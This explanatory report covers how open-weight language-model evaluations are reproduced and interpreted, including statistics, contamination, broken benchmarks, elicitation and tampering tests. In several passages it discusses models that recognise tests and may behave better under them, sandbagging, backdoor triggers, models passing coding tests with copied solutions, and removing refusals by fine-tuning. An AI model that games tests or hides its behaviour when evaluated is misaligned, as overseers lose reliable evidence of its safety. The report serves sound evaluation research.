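An outsider needs the exact weights that the developer tested. (Checking that a downloaded file is the tested model is a separate problem.) They also need the prompt template, which is the fixed text around each question, including the markers for where a user's message begins and ends. An engineer writing for vLLM, a popular program for running models, tried to match Moonshot's near-perfect tool-calling results for Kimi K2. The resulting post, *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, recommends using only copies of the model with a later version of the template.

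The sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p, must match too. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. Temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the effects of both settings on nine small models, using competition mathematics problems. Changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing only top-p by up to 8. Scores also fell when a low limit on output length cut the models off before they reached an answer.

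Developers also differ in how many attempts they count and how they score them. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' list of reasoning models, the number of answers per question ranged from 1 to 64. Some developers average over all attempts, while others count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem half the time would average 50% on it, but would have a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

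If the model can use tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, the outsider needs the same tools and the same software connecting them to the model. *Rollout Cards* lists two public runs of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, whose scores differ by 15.6 points.

Finally, the score depends on how the testing program finds and marks the answer in the model's reply. A crude program might reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two popular testing programs, which differ in their templates and in how they extract answers, and kept everything else the same. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, but the second model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

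Free-text answers often need another model to grade them. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) read 100 transcripts and judged that Kimi K3 had said in all of them that it was being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 93 of them the same way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 73. Agarwal attributes the misses to cutting the transcripts off at 6,000 characters before grading.

Testers rarely report all of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro and found that 98% lacked at least one item on a minimal list of details needed for reproduction. Most of those results came from third parties, so developers aren't the only ones who omit these details.

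*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only 8 of the teams reran the competing models under the same test set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere. When a new model beats a copied score, readers can't tell how much of its lead comes from the model and how much from the set-up.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

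Even if every setting matches and the temperature is zero, the model may not produce the same text twice. The rounding errors that make training hard to repeat exactly also occur when a finished model runs, and they depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

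*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. The answer to one user's question therefore depends partly on how busy the server is.

The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead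 of 26.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how this affects scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One small DeepSeek reasoning model's scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 runs. On a set of 500 easier problems, it was about 1 point. Models that don't reason at length varied less on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of just under 2 points, probably because shorter answers give small errors fewer chances to change the result.

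These runs used a common 16-bit number format. When Yuan and colleagues calculated with 32 bits instead, the variation almost disappeared, but 32-bit calculation takes more memory and time. The fix from Thinking Machines Lab works only if both parties use the same type of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a way to get identical results on different types of processor.

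Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the weights, so it can consistently lower a test score. An outsider can average out random variation by running the test many times, but this would not remove the effect of quantization.

### When another company hosts the model

Few outsiders have the hardware to run the largest open models, so many rent access from hosting companies. They then depend on the host to choose the right settings and software.

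In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI writes that users of an earlier model had often reported strange test scores, many of them caused by incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot then noticed a large gap on one test between scores from its own service and another company's. It tried other companies hosting the model and concluded that such gaps were widespread, but the document does not give their sizes.

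Moonshot now offers six checks for hosts. The first confirms that the host applies the requested settings. Two others test how the model handles images, and another uses long mathematics answers to expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The last two cover tool use and programming, although Moonshot has not released the programming check. Running everything takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

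According to the documentation in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the earlier version of the tool-use check sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares its responses with those from Moonshot's own service. This can show that a host runs the model differently from Moonshot, but not that Moonshot's published scores are correct. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers, so an independent organisation would be a better judge of them.

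Agarwal's audit shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. Kimi K3 scored 0.94 on an honesty test when Moonshot hosted it and 0.508 when another company did. But Moonshot's version also reasoned before answering and ran behind the company's content filter, while the other version did neither. The results therefore can't show which of these differences affected the score, or whether the host itself mattered.

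### How large a difference is too large?

A test has a limited number of questions, so a score depends partly on which questions it happens to include. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, a model's score will be within 1.96 standard errors of what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a model scores 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 198, or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is then about 4 points either way, from roughly 86% to 94%.

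A rerun has its own error, so the difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone. If the errors are independent, it is √2 × 2.1, or about 3 points, and two scores that differ only by chance will be within about 6 points of each other in 95% of cases. Someone who knows only the two scores should therefore treat 86% as compatible with a reported 90%, but 82% as a failed reproduction.

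This rule is too lenient when both parties use the same questions, because chance differences in their scores then come only from randomness in the model's answers, not from the choice of questions. A model that always gets 158 of the 198 questions right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time will average about 90%. The table shows how far apart the developer's and the outsider's scores for such a model could be by chance, using the same 95% standard.

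| Number of runs | Largest difference to expect from chance |
|---|---|
| One each | 4.4 points |
| One by the developer, ten by the outsider | 3.3 points |
| Ten each | 1.4 points |

Repeated runs make the reproduction test much stricter, but an outsider's extra runs can't reduce the noise in the developer's single run. More runs also don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. In this example, even an unlimited number of runs would only narrow the original interval from about 4 points either way to about 3.

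Outsiders can learn even more by comparing the two runs question by question. Suppose the developer's run got 178 questions right and the outsider's got 170, a gap of 4 points. If the outsider's run missed 8 questions that the developer's run got right and gained none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because eight changes in the same direction would happen less than 1% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. If it lost 18 and gained 10, a gap at least that large would happen by chance more than 10% of the time. An outsider can make this comparison only if the developer publishes the result for each question, which is a strong reason to release evaluation logs.

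A failed reproduction is usually a reason to check the set-up before accusing anyone of dishonesty. An outsider who reruns 20 different tests should also expect about one score to fall outside its 95% range by chance.

### Retesting claims about reasoning

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested reported scores, many of them from papers claiming to have improved small reasoning models. They first ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the software's random choices. Scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. That is unsurprising when each question is worth 3.3 points, but many researchers had reported a single run.

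They then tested a larger group of models with the same software and rented hardware, choosing the best sampling settings for each. They ran the smallest tests ten times and the others three times. Several models started from the same small DeepSeek model and were trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The results for four of them are below, with the standard deviation between runs.

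| Model | AIME'24 score | AIME'25 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up. With ten runs per model, its lead of 8.3 points on AIME'24 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Training on worked solutions from larger models also gave consistent improvements. The retest supported these few results, but a single run was not enough to support many others.

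A new method can also look better than it is when the baseline scores are too low. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes how Chandak and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning. They did not see the claimed improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than others had.

### Choosing the best score

A developer can report a real score and still mislead readers by leaving out worse ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and where each model's rating is based on those votes. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before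 the release of Llama 4, an open-weight model.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company could still gain several places by publishing only the better score.

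With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true rating. Real versions also differ in quality, which increases the spread. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models scoring between them. The paper's simulations are less helpful because the reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another.

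Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Readers don't have to trust their motives to accept the experiment with identical copies, since the statistical effect would occur anywhere. The researchers recommend several changes, including publishing every score and limiting each company to a few private versions at a time.

Developers have good reasons to try several versions and keep the best. They can avoid exaggerating its quality by testing the chosen version again and reporting the new result. Outsiders can also retest it once the weights are public, and a score that was partly luck will tend to fall. This works only if the developer released the version it tested. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that a listed model matched the one available to the public.

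### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It can happen by accident, because people post test questions online and developers train models on text from the web. Rerunning a test won't reveal it, since a model that has memorised the answers will give them again. Outsiders can also reproduce a score exactly even when the questions are faulty or the test measures the wrong thing.

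If the training data are public, outsiders can search them for the test questions. A simple program breaks each question into short, overlapping sequences of words and looks for the same sequences in the data. Anyone can do this with Olmo 3, using the data and code that Ai2 released. Finding a question does not prove that it raised the score, so the next step is to compare the model's results on leaked questions with its results on the rest. The search can also easily miss a question that someone has reworded or translated.

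Outsiders who have only a model's weights must infer from its behaviour whether test questions contaminated its training data. They can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, that is good evidence that the model was trained on the question. A model that doesn't may still have been trained on it, because training can improve a model's answers without teaching it to recite the text.

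Another approach is to compare a model's scores on an old test and a newer one. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a Qwen mathematics model with further training. It scored 30.7% on AIME'24, 10 points above the model it was based on, but only 7.8% on the 2025 problems, slightly below that model's 8.7%. Harder questions in 2025 can't easily explain why the gain disappeared, because both models were given the same ones. LIMR's training seems to have suited the older test too closely. This doesn't show that the questions leaked, because developers can get the same effect by repeatedly adjusting a model and keeping whatever raises its score on one test.

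Training on similar material can also raise a score even when no question has leaked. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove such advantages by fine-tuning 61 open-weight models on the same practice questions for each of 24 tests before ranking them. They measured how well the rankings from different tests agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two tests agreed about which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

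This suggests that unequal preparation had caused much of the earlier disagreement. However, Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters and tests with at least 1,000 practice questions, which many newer tests lack. Their method also measures what a model can do after more training. This helps someone choosing a model to adapt, but it can't confirm the score a developer reported for the model as released.

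## When does a test result show that a model is safe or correct?

A reproduced score confirms how well a model answers particular questions under particular settings. It supports a broader claim, such as that the model is good at mathematics or would refuse to help a criminal, only if the questions are representative of the ability or behavior the claim describes. Researchers have few agreed methods for judging whether they are.

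### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. A model's "reasoning" and "harmlessness" are also impossible to observe directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024. A team of 29 specialists recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored answers, and what its makers claimed.

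About 78% of the papers defined the property they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The choice of questions can distort a score in ways that are easy to overlook. Students sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on these problems doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

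The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The 53.4% counts every paper that argued for its benchmark's validity, even if the argument was weak. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### When the test itself is wrong

A test can also mark correct answers as wrong, and anyone who reruns it will repeat the mistake. In 2026, audits found such errors in three of the best-known tests of programming and mathematics.

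SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI released this set in 2024 after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate problem. In February 2026 it had at least six engineers re-review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 problems.

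Many of the hidden tests were too strict. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different function name would fail. Other tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case they covered three bugs, although the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 found hard, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. A higher score might even be a sign that a model had seen the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes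 from a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken.

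Some of the broken tasks make models look better than they are, because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Lax tests, lucky guesses and remembered solutions could all have contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

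FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written and checked by expert mathematicians, had a similar error rate. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed much the same. The errors therefore mattered little for choosing between models, but they gave a misleading picture of how much mathematics AI could do. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same kind of error would make every model look safer than it is.

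Epoch AI keeps almost all the FrontierMath problems private to prevent contamination, so most outsiders couldn't find the errors in them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of it, so one of the companies under test can see questions that its competitors can't.

### How much do clean safety results prove?

Developers often hope for no failures on a safety test, but a model that gives no harmful answer in 300 attempts could still fail fairly often.

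Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of a certain kind of request, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

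| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |

The chat evaluation of K2-Horizon used at most 200 prompts per task. Even if the model never failed on a task, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. If the rate were 1%, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

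The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that the grader catches every failure, but real tests often break these assumptions. If testers produce 300 prompts by rewording ten requests, in the worst case the prompts provide no more evidence than ten independent attempts, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. If the grader catches only 73% of failures, which is how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with Agarwal's reading of the Kimi K3 transcripts, 300 attempts with no detected failures give a limit of about 1.4%.

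The most important assumption is that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Thousands of clean answers in English give no upper bound on the failure rate in Swahili. Attackers also break this assumption, because they search for requests that make the model fail. If only one unusual phrase triggers a backdoor, testers could run 30,000 ordinary prompts without finding it.

A single confirmed failure proves that the model can fail, so safety tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

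### Getting a model to show what it can do

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability. Testers might reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, give it tools, or allow more attempts. They may also have to deal with refusals, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

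Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that testers treat elicitation as an experiment and record every setting they try, including the ones they discard.

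Testers can also tune a prompt too closely to one set of questions, so that part of the gain in score comes from quirks of those questions. The guide recommends dividing the questions into separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It calls these shares a rule of thumb, and lists failure to separate the data among the most common and consequential mistakes.

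The separation makes the final score less precise. Of 200 test questions, only 40 to 60 would remain for that score. For a model that gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 to 15 percentage points either way.

Elicitation also complicates comparisons, because the prompt that suits one model may not suit another. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues' train-before-test method trains every model on the same data before testing it. This changed the rankings and made the results of different tests agree more. For each model, they tried three learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the weights) and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

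The method also provides evidence about construct validity, because two tests that measure the same skill should rank models in a similar order. Zhang and colleagues found that before the extra training, the two mathematics tests agreed about which of two models was better about 78% of the time (an agreement score of 0.55). After the training, they agreed 92% of the time (a score of 0.84).

After the extra training, tests of different skills often agreed nearly as well as tests of the same skill, although they should agree less. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it closely tracked the amount of computing power that developers had used for pretraining. A high score on a medical test may therefore reflect the size of the training run more than medical skill. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such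 large differences in size could hide differences in particular skills.

Equal preparation does not guarantee that testers elicit a model's full ability, and nobody knows how much effort is enough. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists several unsolved problems in a call for research proposals, including how to measure elicitation effort, which new techniques should prompt people to retest an old model, and how easily someone could train a model to do badly on one test of a dangerous ability without being caught. Until researchers can answer these questions, a low score shows what testers managed to elicit, and the model's real ability may be higher.

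### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even 30,000 tests without a failure would be weak evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users.

A model sometimes writes that it thinks it is being tested, as Kimi K3 did in all 100 transcripts that Agarwal read. Testers can count such remarks and report them with the score. But the International Network's guide warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unstated awareness is an open research problem.

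Open weights allow researchers to look inside a model for signs that it can distinguish tests from normal use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model prompts that resembled either tests or normal use and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. At every layer, they subtracted the average activations for normal use from the average for tests. The result is a linear probe, a direction in the activations that may separate the two situations.

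The researchers then tried the probes on 400 prompts from another dataset. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher value than a randomly chosen one from normal use. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5. The best probes scored higher in larger models. The researchers concluded that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law, which they say makes it possible to forecast awareness in future models.

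The evidence for that law is weak:

- The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. They attributed this to possible contamination, but a law that omits a family that doesn't fit is less convincing.
- The paper refers to 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family. Only one of the ten has more than 27 billion parameters, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was itself an outlier.
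- They reported the best layer for each model. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to produce a high score by luck.
- They measured the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently confused tests with normal use would also count as a success.
- For one model, the result changed substantially with the chat template.

A probe might also pick up differences in style, since it could distinguish many of the prompts by their wording alone. For example, one test prompt asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, while one in the second dataset asks for a lecture on project planning. The most important limitation is that the researchers did not measure behaviour. They showed that some models contain information that helps to separate the two kinds of prompt, but not that any model uses it to hide what it would otherwise do. Researchers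 with the weights can investigate whether a model does this by changing its internal state during a test.

### Standards for testing

Public bodies have begun to write down good practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide, published in July, builds on the draft with more detail for outside testers. It recommends that they define what they want to measure, read some of the questions themselves, and check automated grades against human ones.

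NIST work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) proposes statistical models that estimate both how uncertain a score is and how difficult each question is. NIST illustrated the approach with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The difficulty estimates could help auditors find suspicious questions, such as those that strong language models miss more often than weak models do.

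Two other NIST projects concern the tests themselves. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes a draft method from August that would help organisations build assessments around their own goals instead of relying on a general test. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has started testing models on data that developers cannot see. That programme begins with image analysis, so it will not yet help someone check a chatbot.

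The International Network's guide mostly concerns what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Following it will make scores easier to check and compare, but it doesn't cover how to interpret them, so testers will have to decide for themselves what the scores imply about safety.

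According to the guide, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results also hold in the real world. NIST still lists external validity as an open question in measurement science.

### What a safety test would need to predict

Coefficient Giving considers a test of ability valid if high scores correspond to strong real-world performance and low scores to weak performance. A safety test could meet a similar standard, but its makers would first have to specify the outcome it predicts, who will use the model, and under what conditions. For example, people could check a prediction that fewer than one in 1,000 consultation notes will contain an invented treatment, but not a claim that the model is "97% safe".

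A group of hospitals could check the second claim. They could test several transcription models, use each on real consultations, and have doctors compare a random sample of the notes with the recordings. If the models with better test scores also invented fewer treatments, the hospitals would have good reason to rely on the test when choosing the next model. They would still have to repeat the comparison for other languages or a very different kind of clinic.

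Comparing models on rare harms takes far more data. Suppose one model causes harm in one out of 10,000 uses and another in two out of 10,000. Researchers would need records of well over 100,000 uses of each model to distinguish them reliably, and they would have to recognise the harm each time it happened.

Misuse of open-weight models is harder still to study, because nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies. Researchers could instead check whether a quick, cheap test predicts the results of a slow, expensive one. They could score a dozen models on a standard set of harmful requests, then give skilled attackers several months with each. If the models that scored well also took the attackers longest to break, the standard test would be useful for screening new releases. Otherwise, developers would have little reason to cite it as evidence of safety.

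## How should a model be tested when anyone can modify it?

Most safety tests examine a model as its developer released it. But anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model, so these tests may reveal little about the version a malicious person would use. Before publishing weights, a developer also needs to know what other people could turn the model into.

### Why tests of the released model understate the risk

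Users can run a model without its content filters. Refusals are harder to avoid because the developer trained them into the weights, but further training can remove them. Further training can also add abilities, such as using a web browser to research a technical problem. A developer who discovers any of this after release cannot recall the copies.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The released model scored 0 on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the OpenAI researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Anyone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

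Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this difference the "safety gap". They estimate a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts by the share of harmful requests it complies with. A model that answers 70% of these questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.665, so the gap is 0.63.

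Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It widened as the models got larger, because larger models have more knowledge for their refusals to hide. The trend is more informative than the individual scores, since a model that knows nothing but complies with every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing among four options.

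People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning a model on harmless text sometimes makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents and offers it to the public might not notice the change unless it repeats the safety tests.

### How a tampering evaluation works

A tampering evaluation has four steps:

1. Decide what kind of attacker to imitate, including their skills, data and budget.
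2. Modify the model in several ways within that budget.
3. Measure its dangerous abilities and its general abilities before and after.
4. Compare the results with what people can already do using other models and tools.

Testers need to measure general ability because careless training can produce a model that agrees to every request but is no longer very useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the modifications that made models' answers most harmful. One of these cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 59% to 18%. Their main results include only modifications that lowered this score by at most a tenth of its original value.

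The choice of attacker also affects how testers should interpret the result. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises in one set. An attacker searching published code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system would risk detection long before then.

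### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities available from open models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, OpenAI defines High as giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

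Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

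On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse than o3 on the other three. The modified model was generally the most capable open model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

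The modified model did worse than o3 on every hacking test. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Extra training helped little, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

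The second conclusion depends on an uneven comparison. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they probably exaggerated the modified gpt-oss's lead, and the added risk is probably even smaller than they found. But they also relied on a comparison between the released version of gpt-oss and its unmodified rivals, which found that another open model already did about as well on most biology tests. That comparison doesn't show which model would have come out ahead if they had all received the same training, which is the weakness that tampering evaluations are supposed to correct.

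Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they might have made gpt-oss more capable with larger datasets, better tools or additional pretraining on biology. An attacker who does better in any of these areas could produce a more dangerous model than their supposed worst case. Most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

The comparison models are also dated. In the week of the release, Artificial Analysis already ranked gpt-oss-120b below DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 59 on the company's general index, and a Qwen3 model, which scored 64 (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). K2-Horizon reportedly beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer OpenAI model than o3, but this more recent result comes from a single test of tool use.

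None of these rankings measures dangerous biology, so they can't show how far open models have moved past the 2025 baseline in that field. The rankings are more worrying for cybersecurity, where poor tool use was one of the things that limited gpt-oss. OpenAI's result applies to gpt-oss and gives little reassurance about later models such as Kimi K2.5, which independent evaluators have tested separately.

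### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information. A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning that information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions from which they had filtered text related to biological threats.

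The filter could work in two stages. A simple program first looked for listed words such as "pathogen" and let through the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then judged the rest. The second stage took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used for training. However, most of the training data for the two main filtered models went through only the first stage, and every document with two or more listed words was discarded. This was safer but removed many harmless documents.

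O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same questions, so this shortcut could inflate their scores too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model judged each possible answer separately.

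On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for over ten times as long as models with previous defences. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a later-stage defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

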